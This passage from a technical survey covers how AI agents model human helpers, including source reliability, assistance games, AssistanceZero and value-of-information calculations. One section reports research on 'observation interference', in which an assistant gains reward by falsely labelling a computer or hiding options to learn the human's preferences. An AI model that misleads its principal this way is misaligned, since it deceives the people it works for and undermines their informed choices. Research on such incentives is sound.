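Sources can differ in $\beta$ as well as in question cost. *Active teacher selection for reward learning* (2023) describes an agent that uses both to choose which teacher to ask, and that estimates $\beta$ instead of assuming it is known. *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers* (2023) tested teacher selection with 21 simulated teachers that had equal question costs and $\beta$ values from 0 to 4. Choosing teachers by how much their answers should reduce the error in the learned reward clearly beat always asking the teacher with the largest $\beta$.

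A teacher with a very large $\beta$ picks the better of two options whether it is slightly better or far better, so its answers show which option is better but not by how much. A noisier teacher makes more mistakes when the options are close, so the frequency of its mistakes shows how big the difference is. The method therefore asks teachers with a large $\beta$ early in training and noisier ones later.

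The formula treats errors as random, but people also make the same mistakes repeatedly. *Human irrationality* (2021) compared a learner given the simulated person's bias with one that always assumed noisy choice with $\beta = 10$. Assuming the wrong model harmed reward inference far more than the biases themselves did. In one example, a short-sighted person heads for a nearby reward because they cannot see a larger one further away, and the learner with the wrong model infers that the nearby reward is almost as good. *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (2022) argues more generally that if noisy choice cannot explain what people do when the reward is known, a model based on it cannot recover the correct reward from behaviour alone.

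Mathematical results on this problem are more encouraging. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) shows that a learner that assumes people choose perfectly cannot tolerate any error in that assumption, but one that assumes noisy choices can tolerate many kinds of error. According to *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022), the error in the inferred reward grows at most in proportion to the error in the human model if real behaviour meets mild conditions. Under those conditions, a designer can expect a more accurate model of the source to help even if it is imperfect.

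### Learning how reliable a source is

Designers seldom know a source's availability, accuracy or $\beta$ before deploying an agent. Earlier methods for learning a POMDP's probabilities relied on an oracle to reveal the true state, and had to solve between a thousand and a million candidate POMDPs even for problems as small as the tiger problem. Rosenthal and colleagues' algorithm, LM-HOP, needs no oracle and keeps only one model. The robot usually follows its current policy but sometimes tries a random action, and it updates its estimates of availability and accuracy after each question. It computes a new policy only when a statistical test detects a significant change in the estimates.

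A simulation tested LM-HOP with five locations and two people, who answered 70 and 40 percent of questions. The robot's estimates settled at 67 and 41 percent after 1,000 to 2,000 runs, and it computed a new policy only 20 to 30 times. This took little computing, but 1,000 runs is a long time for two office workers to be questioned by a robot that is still learning when to ask.

The robot's estimates of how often each person answers may never become exact, because a lost robot does not know whose office it has reached. When nobody answers, it counts part of the failure against each person whose office it might be at, so its estimate for someone who always answers is lowered by a neighbour who never does.

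Learning also lowered the average reward. LM-HOP earned 3.02 per run, compared with 5.58 for a policy that knew the true values from the start and 4.74 for a version that never experimented. Rosenthal and colleagues still prefer LM-HOP because the version without experiments earned very little whenever it began with the route past the less available person.

Asmar and Kochenderfer treat the source's reliability, $\beta$, as part of the hidden state. Their agent considers five possible values of $\beta$ (0, 1, 2, 5 and 10) and keeps a joint belief over these values and the state of the world. Its confidence in the source rises when a suggestion fits what the agent has seen and falls when it doesn't. The agent can ask for a suggestion at any time.

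One test uses Tag, a game in which the agent must catch a moving target on a grid. The table shows averages per trial for a source that makes random suggestions and for a good one with $\beta = 5$. Rewards are negative because catching the target takes time, so numbers closer to zero are better.

| Agent | Questions, random source | Reward, random source | Questions, good source | Reward, good source |
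|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never asks | 0 | −10.77 | 0 | −10.77 |
| Assumes $\beta = 5$ | 21.57 | −15.01 | 3.53 | −7.34 |
| Learns $\beta$ | 0.33 | −11.28 | 3.22 | −7.36 |
| Learns $\beta$, expects it to change | 5.75 | −12.64 | 3.04 | −7.41 |

When the source answers at random, the agent that assumes a good source asks it more than 21 questions per trial and does much worse than if it had never asked. The agent that learns $\beta$ asks the random source about five questions over 15 trials and then mostly stops. With a good source, it does almost as well as the agent that correctly assumed a good source from the start.

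The last agent in the table assumes that the source's $\beta$ has a 5 percent chance of changing at every step, as it might when an operator tires. The agent keeps returning to the random source in case its suggestions have improved. This is wasteful when the source never changes, but when Asmar and Kochenderfer changed the source's reliability partway through, this agent recovered faster than the one that assumed a fixed $\beta$.

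An agent's initial belief about a source deserves as much care as its belief about the task, because a wrong belief can keep it from discovering that the source is good. In a second game, in which a rover collects rocks and each question carries a penalty of 1, the learning agents never asked anything, even when the source had a $\beta$ of 10. Their initial belief made the first question seem not worth the penalty, and without asking they could not find out that they were wrong. An agent that assumed $\beta = 5$ asked that source 2.65 questions per trial and earned 11.8, compared with 10.2 for an agent that never asked.

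All of these sources followed the noisy-choice formula. Asmar and Kochenderfer also tested one that did not, a simulated sensor that named a direction only when the target was near certain walls. The learning agents still earned about −7.4 in Tag, far better than without suggestions, so the formula can be useful even when it describes the source badly.

### When asking changes the source

So far, a source's reliability has not depended on the agent's own questions, but people get tired of answering. Rosenthal and Veloso (2012), in *Mobile Robot Planning to Seek Help with Spatially-Situated Tasks*, surveyed 50 people about a robot that cannot press lift buttons and must fetch someone to do it. Both the number of requests in the past week and the time since the last one significantly affected whether people expected to help. After an ordinary request, 69 percent were willing to help again within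 eight hours, compared with 47 percent if they had walked to the lift and found somebody else already there.

These were predictions about an imagined robot. Nanavati, Mavrogiannis and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Human Helpfulness with Individual and Contextual Factors for Robot Planning*, measured what people did. They had 140 online participants do timed maintenance jobs in a virtual office while a robot asked to be shown to a room. Over 1,260 requests, participants gave the right help 29.3 percent of the time, clicked "Can't Help" 21.3 percent of the time and ignored the robot 45.3 percent of the time. The fitted model is

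$$P(\text{help}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-f}}, \qquad f = h - 0.05 - 5.90\,b - 8.60\,b\rho$$

In this formula, $b$ is how busy the person is, from 0 (free) to 1 (no time to spare), and $\rho$ is the share of the last five encounters in which the robot asked for help. The term $h$ is the person's own helpfulness, which the robot cannot observe. It has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of about 2.4.

Because $\rho$ appears in the model only multiplied by $b$, frequent requests have no effect on people with free time, and the average person on a break helps about 49 percent of the time. At the study's medium level of busyness ($b = 1/7$), the model predicts that the average person helps 24 percent of the time if the robot asks at one encounter in five, and 11 percent if it asks at every encounter. Differences between people have a larger effect: at the lower request rate, a person one standard deviation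 above average in helpfulness helps 78 percent of the time, and a person one standard deviation below helps 3 percent.

Nanavati and colleagues then used the model in a planner and tested it with 100 new participants. On average, the robot asked 7.8 times and received help 3.8 times. A planner that ignored individual differences asked 9.6 times and received help 3.3 times, and one that ignored busyness and frequency asked 10.4 times and received help 3.5 times. They slowed the robot's learning about each person because the model mispredicted 22 percent of responses and a single refusal might not mean that the person was unhelpful. They also warn that a robot that learns who is helpful will burden those people most, and that they may disproportionately be women.

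Asking can also change what a person thinks of the agent. In *Trust-Aware Assistance Seeking in Human-Supervised Autonomy* (Mangalindan, Rovira and Srivastava, 2024), people supervised a simulated robot that collects objects from shelves. The robot could try to pick up an object or ask the supervisor to take over its arm, and the supervisor could interrupt an attempt that looked likely to fail. The paper's POMDP treats the supervisor's trust as a hidden state, either high or low. In hard trials, supervisors let the robot proceed 94 percent of the time when trust was high and 43 percent when it was low.

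The researchers estimated from 33 participants' data that asking for help in a hard trial turns low trust into high trust with a probability of 0.13. Their stated uncertainty is 0.17, so the true effect could be zero. The best policy under the model is to ask only in hard trials where the probability of high trust is below about 0.73. In a test with 18 other people, this policy reached a median score of 84, compared with 69 for a policy that never asked.

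That result does not show that asking builds trust, because the rewards explain the policy without it. A successful attempt earned 3, a failed one −4, an interrupted one 0 and a request for help 1. The robot succeeded in 75 percent of hard trials, so an attempt that the supervisor allows is worth $0.75 \times 3 - 0.25 \times 4 = 1.25$. If $b$ is the probability of high trust, asking is better right now when

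$$1.25\,(0.94\,b + 0.43\,(1-b)) < 1$$

This holds when $b$ is below about 0.73, the same threshold as in the full policy. The robot asks a distrustful supervisor because that supervisor would probably interrupt anyway. A questionnaire gives better evidence for an effect on trust. Participants' trust scores averaged 50.7 after working with the robot that asked and 44.9 after working with the one that did not.

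### When the source model is wrong

An agent that overrates its source **asks too often**, as in the Tag experiment. Language models often do this even when given correct figures for the source's accuracy and the score penalty for asking. *Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering* (You, Jia and colleagues, 2026) gave seven models these figures for an expert. With no penalty, raising the stated accuracy from 60 to 95 percent would have led a model that maximised its expected score to increase the share of questions on which it consulted the expert by 42 to 72 percentage points. The actual changes ranged from a fall of 4.3 points to a rise of 5.6. At the highest penalty, even a correct expert answer scored less than the model's own wrong answer, but the models still consulted the expert on 21 to 94 percent of questions.

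Telling a language model about its source therefore doesn't guarantee that it will use the information. In a related task, You et al. used a simple rule outside the model to choose between the model's answer and the expert's, based on which had the higher expected score. This gained 0.18 to 0.27 points per question over the models' own choices.

An agent with the wrong source model may also **trust bad answers**. Suppose the colleague in the report example is right 60 percent of the time, but the agent assumes 95 percent. If the colleague says "calendar", the agent's belief in that reading rises to 0.93, when it should be 0.5. In an example from *PersonaCUABench* (2026), a test of computer-using agents with simulated users, the agent asks which year the user means. All four simulated users answer 2025 or 2026, although the website only has data for 2024. All four attempts fail, while an attempt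 that uses the original request without asking a question succeeds.

Finally, an agent may **take silence for consent**. For example, an agent might write, "I will build the fiscal report unless you object", to a manager who reads only half of such messages but objects to every wrong plan they read. The manager will certainly stay silent if they mean "fiscal", and will stay silent with a probability of 0.5 if they mean "calendar", so silence should raise the agent's belief in "fiscal" from 0.6 to 0.75. An agent that assumes the manager reads everything would become certain. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) studies robots that are wrong about what feedback a person could have given. In the most extreme case, the robot becomes strongly convinced of the opposite of what the person wants.

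Some errors in a source model do little harm. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues made simulated users reply to a fifth of questions with vague remarks such as "I don't remember exactly", a kind of reply their agent's source model did not include. The agent still gave more accurate final answers than the alternatives when its first answer ended the conversation. It also kept performing well when the share of such replies rose to as much as 90 percent, while agents that relied on prompting got worse. A vague reply does less harm than a confident wrong one because it gives the agent little reason to change its belief.

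An agent can also protect itself by recording where each fact came from. *The First Step of Decision Making* (She, Lu and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that turns a manager's description of a problem, such as planning production, into a mathematical model. The system records the evidence, source and status of every missing fact, and hands the problem to a person if something essential remains unresolved. Simulated users gave it complete, partial, uncertain, mistaken or conflicting information, and it fully repaired between 89 and 92 percent of the descriptions with each kind. However, the correct facts were always obtainable within the five replies the system could request, whereas a colleague who sincerely believes a wrong answer would repeat it every time.

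### Sources that do not know the answer

Most source models give each person a single accuracy, but accuracy also depends on the question. *Asking What Matters* (2026), a study of coding agents, gives the example "What is the internal state of the cache manager?" The answer might be very useful, but a typical user cannot supply it. A manager who is right 95 percent of the time about a report's purpose may be no better than chance about which database table feeds it. An agent with a single $\eta$ or $\beta$ for the manager would trust both answers equally. Models also usually treat the question cost as known and fixed, although it rises when many agents wait for the same person.

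Researchers rarely test whether the person knows what they want. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tell their simulated user, "You know what you meant". The noisy-choice formula also assumes this, because it requires a true context $c$ to give each answer a value. A low $\beta$ describes someone who has a preference but reports it badly, rather than someone who hasn't formed one.

A manager who has never thought about which quarter the report should cover may still say "fiscal" when an agent offers two options. The agent's belief that the manager wants the fiscal quarter then rises to 0.857 or higher, even though the manager had no preference before being asked and may change their mind on seeing the report. Some models represent people as learning their own preferences over time, but an agent with an ordinary source model would treat the first answer as a mistake and conclude that the manager is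 unreliable.

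## Modelling the human as a partner with the same goal

A source model predicts how a person will answer but leaves out the person's reasons for answering. A manager who wants a good report will try to be understood and may word a request differently after learning how the agent interprets such requests. An *assistance game* models this behaviour by having both the human and the agent choose a policy.

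### Two players and one reward function

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, define the game as a tuple

$$M = \langle S, \{A^H, A^R\}, T, \{\Theta, R\}, P_0, \gamma \rangle$$

$S$ is the set of world states, and $A^H$ and $A^R$ are the actions of the human and the robot. The transition probabilities $T(s' \mid s, a^H, a^R)$ depend on both actions. $\Theta$ is the set of possible reward parameters, and $R(s, a^H, a^R; \theta)$ is the reward when the true parameter is $\theta$. Both players know the distribution $P_0$, which gives the probabilities of the starting state and of $\theta$.

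At the start, only the human learns $\theta$. Then, at every step, both players see the state, choose their actions, observe what the other did and receive the same reward. The designer doesn't have to add a bonus for teaching or learning, because both players gain when the robot understands the goal better. A hidden-goal MDP treats the human as part of the environment, so it cannot represent a human who changes their behaviour to teach the robot.

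Games of this kind are usually very hard to solve because both players keep gaining private information. Each has to consider everything the other might have seen, and general methods take doubly exponential time. In an assistance game, the only private information is $\theta$, which never changes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use this to turn the game into a POMDP with a single decision maker, an imaginary coordinator who sees everything except $\theta$. At each step, the coordinator gives the robot an action and gives the human a rule that assigns an action to each possible $\theta$. The POMDP has only $|S| \cdot |\Theta|$ states, and there is an optimal pair of policies that depends only on the world state and the robot's belief about $\theta$.

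But the coordinator has many more actions to choose from. There are $|A^H|^{|\Theta|}$ possible rules for the human, so a human with three actions has 9 rules if there are two possible goals, and about 3.5 billion if there are twenty. Designers often avoid this by fixing the human's policy, as Nguyen-Hien and colleagues do, but the plan then leaves out how the human might adjust to the agent.

### Why the human may teach

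Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a small example to show that the move that would be best if the human were doing the task alone may not be the best move in the game. A human and a robot make paperclips and staples. Each paperclip is worth $\theta$ and each staple $1-\theta$, where $\theta$ is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The human goes first and makes two staples, two paperclips or one of each. The robot watches, then makes either 90 of one item or 50 of each.

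Suppose $\theta$ is 0.49. Two staples are worth 1.02 and one of each item is worth 1, so a human who ignores the robot makes two staples. A robot that expects this behaviour learns only that $\theta$ is below 0.5, so it makes 90 staples, worth 45.9, for a total of 46.92. If the human makes one of each, the robot concludes that the two items are about equally valuable and makes 50 of each, for a total of 51. The human's own items are then worth 0.02 less, but the total is about 4.1 higher.

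The same calculation shows how far the human should go. Making one of each is better than making staples when

$$1 + 50 > (2 + 90)(1-\theta)$$

which holds when $\theta$ is above $41/92$, or about 0.446. By symmetry, the upper limit is $51/92$, or about 0.554. In the best joint policy, the human makes one of each throughout this range. A robot that assumes it is watching an expert at work will therefore misread a human who is trying to teach.

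Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also tested teaching in a simulated navigation task, in which the human steers the robot around a grid and the robot then acts alone. A simulated expert went straight to the spot with the highest reward and stayed there. A simulated teacher also visited other valuable spots, and the robot's regret was significantly lower than after the expert's demonstration. Teaching worked best when the robot assumed the human made some mistakes. If it assumed perfect choices, many reward functions predicted the same route, and the teacher could not show the robot which one was true.

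A manager could use the same idea for the quarterly report. Suppose that adding "fiscal" or "calendar" to the request takes effort that reduces the reward by 1, as does answering a question. If the agent always asks, the expected reward is $10 - 1 = 9$. The manager could instead add "calendar" only when they mean the calendar quarter, while the agent reads a plain "quarter" as fiscal. The expected reward is then $10 - 0.4 \times 1 = 9.6$, because the manager adds the word only 40 percent of the time.

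The arrangement works only if both the manager and the agent know it. If the manager never adds the word, the agent always builds the fiscal report, which is worth only 6 on average. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that in reality nobody can program both players to follow an agreed policy, and they leave how to reach such an agreement to future work. An agent that cannot rely on an agreement has a reason to ask explicitly.

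### One policy for learning and acting

A designer could also build two separate modules, one that learns the reward function from the human and one that acts on it. A single policy that does both can make better plans, as Rohin Shah, who led the 2020 paper *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning*, explained on the podcast TalkRL.

In Shah's main example, a robot has to bake a pie for Alice, who is at the office and cannot answer questions. The robot doesn't know whether she wants apple, blueberry or cherry, and a guess would probably be wrong. All three pies have the same crust, so an assistive robot can make the crust, wait for Alice to come home, ask which filling she wants and then finish the pie. This plan includes a question that the robot cannot ask yet and a different next step for each answer. A system that must finish learning before it acts cannot represent such a plan.

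A combined policy can also favour questions whose answers are likely to affect what the robot does. A household robot designed only to learn Alice's reward function might ask when she likes to eat dinner, what colour she would paint her house, and where she would hide if Martians landed, since each answer would reveal something about her preferences. A robot that also plans its own actions can predict that the Martian question will probably never matter, and postpone it unless there are signs of an invasion.

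The robot can learn from what Alice does as well as from what she says. It might start by putting dirty dishes in the dishwasher, which is useful under almost any goal, and then fetch a mixing bowl when it sees her collecting ingredients for a pie. A robot that learns and helps in separate phases would have to watch her bake one pie before it could help with the next.

Running the learning module again after every action would remove part of this difference, since the robot could then use new information during the task. Its acting module would still choose each step as if no more answers were coming, so it would have no reason to prefer steps that leave more options available. Shah says the two approaches are equivalent if all communication happens before the robot acts. The comparison concerns how the finished system behaves, and developers can use human feedback to train either kind.

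### AssistanceZero

These arguments describe ideal policies, but for years researchers could compute such policies only for very small games. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) trained an assistant for a much larger game. A human and an assistant build a house together in a version of Minecraft, and only the human can see the plan. The building area is an 11 by 10 by 10 grid, with ten block types including air. There are about $10^{400}$ possible plans, compared with fewer than 20 goals in earlier work. Placing or breaking a block correctly earns 1 point, and doing so incorrectly loses 1.

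The researchers first needed a simulated human to train with. They recorded five people over 18 building sessions, half alone and half with an experienced player as assistant, and trained a neural network to imitate them. The network predicted people's actions well but built too slowly, finishing 41 percent of a house in ten minutes, compared with 80 percent for real people. Adding a search for actions that advance the plan raised this to 75 percent. Models that only maximised reward finished the whole house in that time but predicted real behaviour badly.

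Training the assistant then repeats these steps:

1. A second neural network reads the history of the game. It predicts which block belongs in each position, what the human will do next, which assistant actions look promising and how much reward is still to come.
2. A tree search tries out possible assistant actions. For each one, it samples a human response from the network's predictions and estimates the reward by averaging over the possible plans.
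3. The assistant acts on the result of the search, and the simulated human plays alongside it.
4. The network learns from the finished games, in which the training program can see the true plan and what the human did.

The network has separate outputs for predicting the goal and choosing an action, but the search uses both. The search follows possible human responses and updates the predicted plan after each one, so it can account for what the assistant will learn later, as Shah recommends.

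The main alternative was PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that learns directly from reward without such a search. When paired with the simple imitation model, the best PPO assistant built 7 percent of the house and AssistanceZero built 27 percent. Laidlaw and colleagues think PPO failed because most early attempts to place or break blocks were wrong, so it learned to do almost nothing.

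They also compared AssistanceZero with two assistants that learned by imitation, this time using the better simulated human. The "pretrained" assistant learned to predict a simulated builder's actions without seeing the plan. The "fine-tuned" assistant was trained further on the experienced player's recorded sessions.

| Assistant | House completed | Blocks the human placed or broke | Share of the house built by the assistant |
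|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 245 | – |
| Pretrained | 89.8% | 240 | 2.3% |
| Fine-tuned | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

AssistanceZero saved the simulated human about 27 percent of the work. The small gain in completion was within the margin of error. Laidlaw and colleagues did not include an assistant trained on human ratings of its actions, the usual method for chatbots, because they thought ratings of single moves in this game would mean little.

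After a practice round, sixteen people built a house alone and with each of three assistants, in random order. They rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the fine-tuned assistant and 4.0 for an expert human. They also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone.

The assistant could only move, place a block, break a block or do nothing, so it could not ask questions in words and learned about the plan only from the human's actions. Corrections were especially informative. When the assistant built walls too high and the human broke one of the extra blocks, it worked out the right height and removed the other extra blocks. This works because removing a misplaced block takes little effort. An agent that waited for the manager to correct the wrong quarterly report would already have wasted most of the work.

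Laidlaw and colleagues propose a version for language models, in which the actions are chat messages, one model plays the user, and another judges whether the task was completed. They expect this training to reward clarifying questions but did not test it.

### Hiding information to learn a preference

An agent that shares the human's goal can still have a reason to mislead them. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) studies games in which neither player sees everything. It defines observation interference as the assistant taking an action that gives the human less information than another action with the same effect on the world and the same immediate reward.

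In one example, a human chooses between two computers for a job, and the assistant will later choose a computer for another job on the human's behalf. The human cares a lot about whether a computer is built for graphics processors or ordinary processors, and a little about the processor's brand. The assistant knows neither preference. If both computers have ordinary processors, the assistant can learn only the preferred brand from the human's choice. It can learn the more important preference by making one of the computers look as if it has a graphics processor.

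The false label can raise the expected total value of the two jobs. Suppose the right brand is worth 1 in the first job, the right type of computer is worth 10 in the second, and the assistant starts with even odds on each preference. If it shows the computers as they are, the human gets the right brand but the assistant has to guess the type later, for an expected total of $1 + 5 = 6$. With the false label, the human gets the right brand only half the time, but the assistant always chooses the right type later, for an expected total of $0.5 + 10 = 10.5$.

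Emmons and colleagues prove that this incentive disappears under either of two conditions:

- **The players can exchange messages freely.** There is then an optimal pair of policies in which the assistant doesn't interfere and the human simply takes what they see at face value.
- **The human plays optimally, and the assistant has no private information.** The human could choose the first computer to signal a preference for graphics machines and the second to signal the opposite, whichever brand they prefer. Emmons and colleagues consider such a code implausible, since both players would have to agree on it beforehand.

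Their messages do not reduce the reward. If asking a question in the numerical example reduced it by $k$, the total would be $1 + 10 - k$, which is better than the false label only when $k$ is below 0.5. Emmons and colleagues similarly note that asking every time would be cumbersome for an assistant with many decisions to make. The reward in this example also includes no penalty for misleading the human, so a designer who objects to this has to add one or forbid the action.

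The assistant may also hide information to convey what it knows. For example, if it can see which software versions will work but can't tell the human, it can remove the others from the list. This too is unnecessary if the assistant can send messages.

A third incentive comes from human error. Suppose one of two command options is worth 0, and the better one is worth either 1 or 7 with equal probability. A full manual gives the better option's exact value, while a short summary only identifies which option is better, leaving its expected value at 4. If the human follows the noisy-choice formula with $\beta = 1$, the average reward is about 3.93 with the summary and 3.86 with the manual, because the human makes more mistakes when the manual shows that the options are close. The assistant therefore gains by hiding information, even though neither player knows anything that the other doesn't.

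### A human who is still learning

An assistance game assumes that the human knows $\theta$ from the start. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) drops this assumption. In a multi-armed bandit problem, someone repeatedly chooses among several options, called arms, and learns how good each one is by trying it. In the assistive version, the human suggests an arm and the robot decides which arm to pull. The human then experiences the reward, which the robot never sees.

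If the human already knows the arms and suggests the best one most often, the robot can pull whichever arm they have suggested most, and its expected total regret stays finite however long they play. The same rule can fail permanently with a human who is still learning. Suppose one arm has a known value and the other is better but untested. After an unlucky first try, the human may suggest only the known arm. If the robot then pulls only that arm, the human never gets the experience that would change their mind.

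Chan and colleagues solve this by having the robot try every arm occasionally, but less and less often, and otherwise pull the arm the human has suggested most. The average regret per round then falls to zero if the human most often suggests the arm that has looked best so far. The trained policies they examined tended to follow a similar order, trying the arms for the human, watching what the human suggested, and then keeping to the arm that seemed best.

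A person who learns poorly alone can be easier to assist than one who learns well. For example, someone who repeats an arm after a success and switches after a failure will, when playing alone, keep returning to bad arms forever. But a robot can infer from each of this person's suggestions exactly whether the last pull succeeded, so it can do as well as the best possible player who sees the rewards directly.

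This suggests that if a manager has never considered whether the report should cover the fiscal or calendar quarter, the agent could draft a page of each version and let the manager compare them, rather than ask which one and treat the reply as settled. Drafting both takes more work than asking, but the manager's choice would then be based on experience.

### Learning to cooperate over many rounds

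The human and the agent could also learn to understand each other by working together repeatedly. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies a game with $T$ rounds. In each round, the human sees a preference $\theta$, which may differ from the last one, and takes an action. The assistant sees only that action and responds, and both receive a reward between 0 and 1. The human therefore has to choose actions that convey information about $\theta$ as well as contribute to the task.

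They compare the players with the best fixed pair of policies in hindsight. One policy gives the human an action for each preference, and the other gives the assistant a response to each human action. Their measure is the *$\alpha$-assistance regret*:

$$\alpha \max_{\pi_H, \pi_A} \sum_{t=1}^{T} r(\pi_H, \pi_A; \theta^{(t)}) - \sum_{t=1}^{T} r(\pi_H^{(t)}, \pi_A^{(t)}; \theta^{(t)})$$

The factor $\alpha$ is the fraction of the best pair's reward that the players aim for. Even a small game has too many pairs to check one by one. If there are ten preferences and each player has five actions, there are $5^{10} \times 5^5$, or about 30 billion, pairs.

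Ananthakrishnan and colleagues give the first efficient algorithms with a guarantee for this problem, using $\alpha = 1 - 1/e$ (about 0.63). The human's algorithm computes a good joint plan and changes it rarely, while the assistant's algorithm adapts quickly after each change. Their regret over $T$ rounds grows roughly as $T^{3/4}$. If the players start with a shared code that links sequences of human actions to assistant policies, it grows roughly as $\sqrt{T}$, the best possible rate apart from logarithmic factors. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the average shortfall after 10,000 rounds would be about 0.1 per round without the code and 0.01 with it.

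Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove that, unless RP = NP, no algorithm with polynomial running time per round can guarantee a fraction larger than 0.63 with regret that is polynomial in the size of the game and grows substantially more slowly than $T$. RP = NP would mean that every problem in NP has a fast randomised algorithm, which most computer scientists doubt. If the best pair would earn 0.9 per round, the guarantee approaches only about 0.57. This is a worst-case result, and particular games may allow much better play.

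The guarantee also requires that both players follow suitable learning algorithms and that the sequence of preferences not depend on what they do. Unlike the agent in the report example, the assistant sees its reward after every round.

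## Computing what a question is worth

An agent with a belief about the task and a model of the source can calculate a question's *value of information*, the expected gain in reward from having the answer, and compare it with the penalty for asking. *Optimal Value of Information in Graphical Models* (Krause and Guestrin, 2014) traces the idea to a 1966 decision analysis paper by Ronald Howard.

Suppose the agent has belief $b$ and considers question $q$. Let $b_y$ be its belief after answer $y$, and let $\rho(b,a)$ again be the expected reward of action $a$. The value of information is

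$$\text{VoI}(q,b) = \sum_y P(y \mid q,b)\,\max_a \rho(b_y,a) \;-\; \max_a \rho(b,a)$$

The first term is the average reward if the agent hears the answer and then takes the best action. The second is the average reward of the best action without an answer. The agent should ask if the difference exceeds the penalty for asking. If this is true of several questions, it should choose the one whose difference exceeds its penalty by the most. In a task with many steps, the same calculation uses whole policies instead of single actions.

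### The quarterly report again

If the agent doesn't ask, it builds the fiscal report and expects to earn 6. If the manager always tells the truth, the agent will build the right report after either answer and earn 10. The answer is therefore worth 4, and the agent should ask if the question cost is below 4.

A less reliable colleague's answer is worth less. If the colleague is right with probability $\eta$, an agent that follows the answer earns $10\eta$ on average, so the answer is worth $10\eta - 6$. At 80 percent accuracy that is 2, and at 60 percent it is 0. Between 50 and 60 percent it stays at 0, because hearing "calendar" would not change the agent's belief enough to stop it from building the fiscal report. An agent that wrongly thinks a 60 percent colleague is right 95 percent of the time will calculate a value of 3.5, and might accept a cost of 3 for an answer worth nothing.

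The value of a question also depends on how sure the agent already is. With a truthful manager, it is 10 times the probability that the agent's best guess is wrong, which gives 5 at even odds and 1 when the agent is 90 percent sure. If asking lowers the agent's payoff by 1, the agent should ask whenever it is less than 90 percent sure. This threshold changes with the stakes. If the wrong report were worth −90, a guess made with 90 percent confidence would be worth $0.9 \times 10 - 0.1 \times 90 = 0$, and a truthful answer would be worth 10.

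The second term of the formula should include whatever the agent would learn without asking. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues therefore count the corrections a user might make after seeing a wrong result. Suppose the manager would send back a wrong report and the agent would then build the right one, at a total loss of 3 for the wasted work and the manager's trouble. Guessing is now worth $0.6 \times 10 + 0.4 \times 7 = 8.8$, so a truthful answer is worth only 1.2. In their tests with the language model Llama-3.1-8B and simulated users, the assistant that made this calculation needed fewer questions and corrections in total than every other method when users could correct it.

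### Why an answer cannot hurt on average

The value of information is never negative if the agent's model is right, because the agent can always ignore the answer. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues give a short proof for a fixed set of actions. The agent's possible beliefs after the answer, weighted by how likely each answer is, average to its current belief, so any single action has the same expected value before and after the question. Choosing the best action for each answer is at least as good on average as choosing one action in advance, and the gain is zero if the agent would do the same thing whatever the answer.

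The proof assumes that the agent assigns the right probabilities to the possible answers and that asking changes only what it knows. If the agent overrates its source, or its questions make the manager less willing to help, even a question that takes no time or money can leave the agent worse off.

### Uncertainty that does not matter

Many systems choose questions by *information gain*, the expected fall in the entropy of the agent's belief. This measures how much the agent expects to learn, but not whether it can use the information.

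Suppose the agent can also ask the manager which of eight board members will open the report first. All eight are equally likely, so a truthful answer removes $\log_2 8 = 3$ bits of uncertainty, compared with about 0.97 bits for the answer to "fiscal or calendar?" An agent that maximises information gain would therefore ask about the board members. But if it would build the same report whoever opens it first, that answer is worth 0, while the answer about the quarter is worth 4.

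Nguyen-Hien and colleagues compared two assistants on ambiguous factual questions. The assistants differed only in that one estimated the value of information and the other estimated information gain. With Llama-3.1-8B, the value-based assistant's best correctness score was 0.55 out of 1, reached after an average of 5.6 questions. The information-gain assistant asked up to nine questions and stayed below 0.54. With GPT-5.4-mini, methods that aimed to reduce uncertainty asked 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions as the value-based assistant for about the same correctness. The reduction in questions is clearer than the gain in correctness, which is small on a scale where Llama-3.1-8B scored only 0.62 even when it just had to rephrase the right answer.

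Macke, Mirsky and Stone (2021), in *Expected Value of Communication for Planning in Ad Hoc Teamwork*, turn the same point into a test for an agent helping a teammate whose goal it doesn't know. A question about two possible goals can be useful only while the teammate's behaviour fits both and the agent would act differently for each. In their grid example, the teammate's moves can leave its goal unclear for up to five steps. If the agent's best path depends on the goal from step 4 onwards, a question can be useful only at steps 4 and 5. From another starting square, the agent's path doesn't depend on the goal until step 7, when it will already have seen where the teammate is going and has no reason to ask.

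Information gain makes more sense when the agent does not yet know which decisions it will face. An assistant that will work for the same manager for years may benefit from learning about preferences that do not affect this quarter's report.

### Expected Myopic Gain

Cohn, Maxim and colleagues, in *Selecting Operator Queries using Expected Myopic Gain*, apply the value of information to an agent that is unsure about the rewards or transition probabilities of a whole MDP and can ask its human operator about them. The agent's belief $\mu$ is a probability distribution over possible MDPs. The policy $\pi^*_\mu$ has the highest expected value under that belief. If the agent asks question $q$ and hears answer $o$, its belief changes to $\mu'$, and the gain is

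$$\text{Gain}(q,o) = \mathbb{E}_{M \sim \mu'}\!\left[V_M^{\pi^*_{\mu'}}(s)\right] - \mathbb{E}_{M \sim \mu'}\!\left[V_M^{\pi^*_{\mu}}(s)\right]$$

Here $V_M^{\pi}(s)$ is the value of policy $\pi$ in MDP $M$ from the agent's current state $s$. The first term uses the new policy and the second uses the old one, but both use the new belief.

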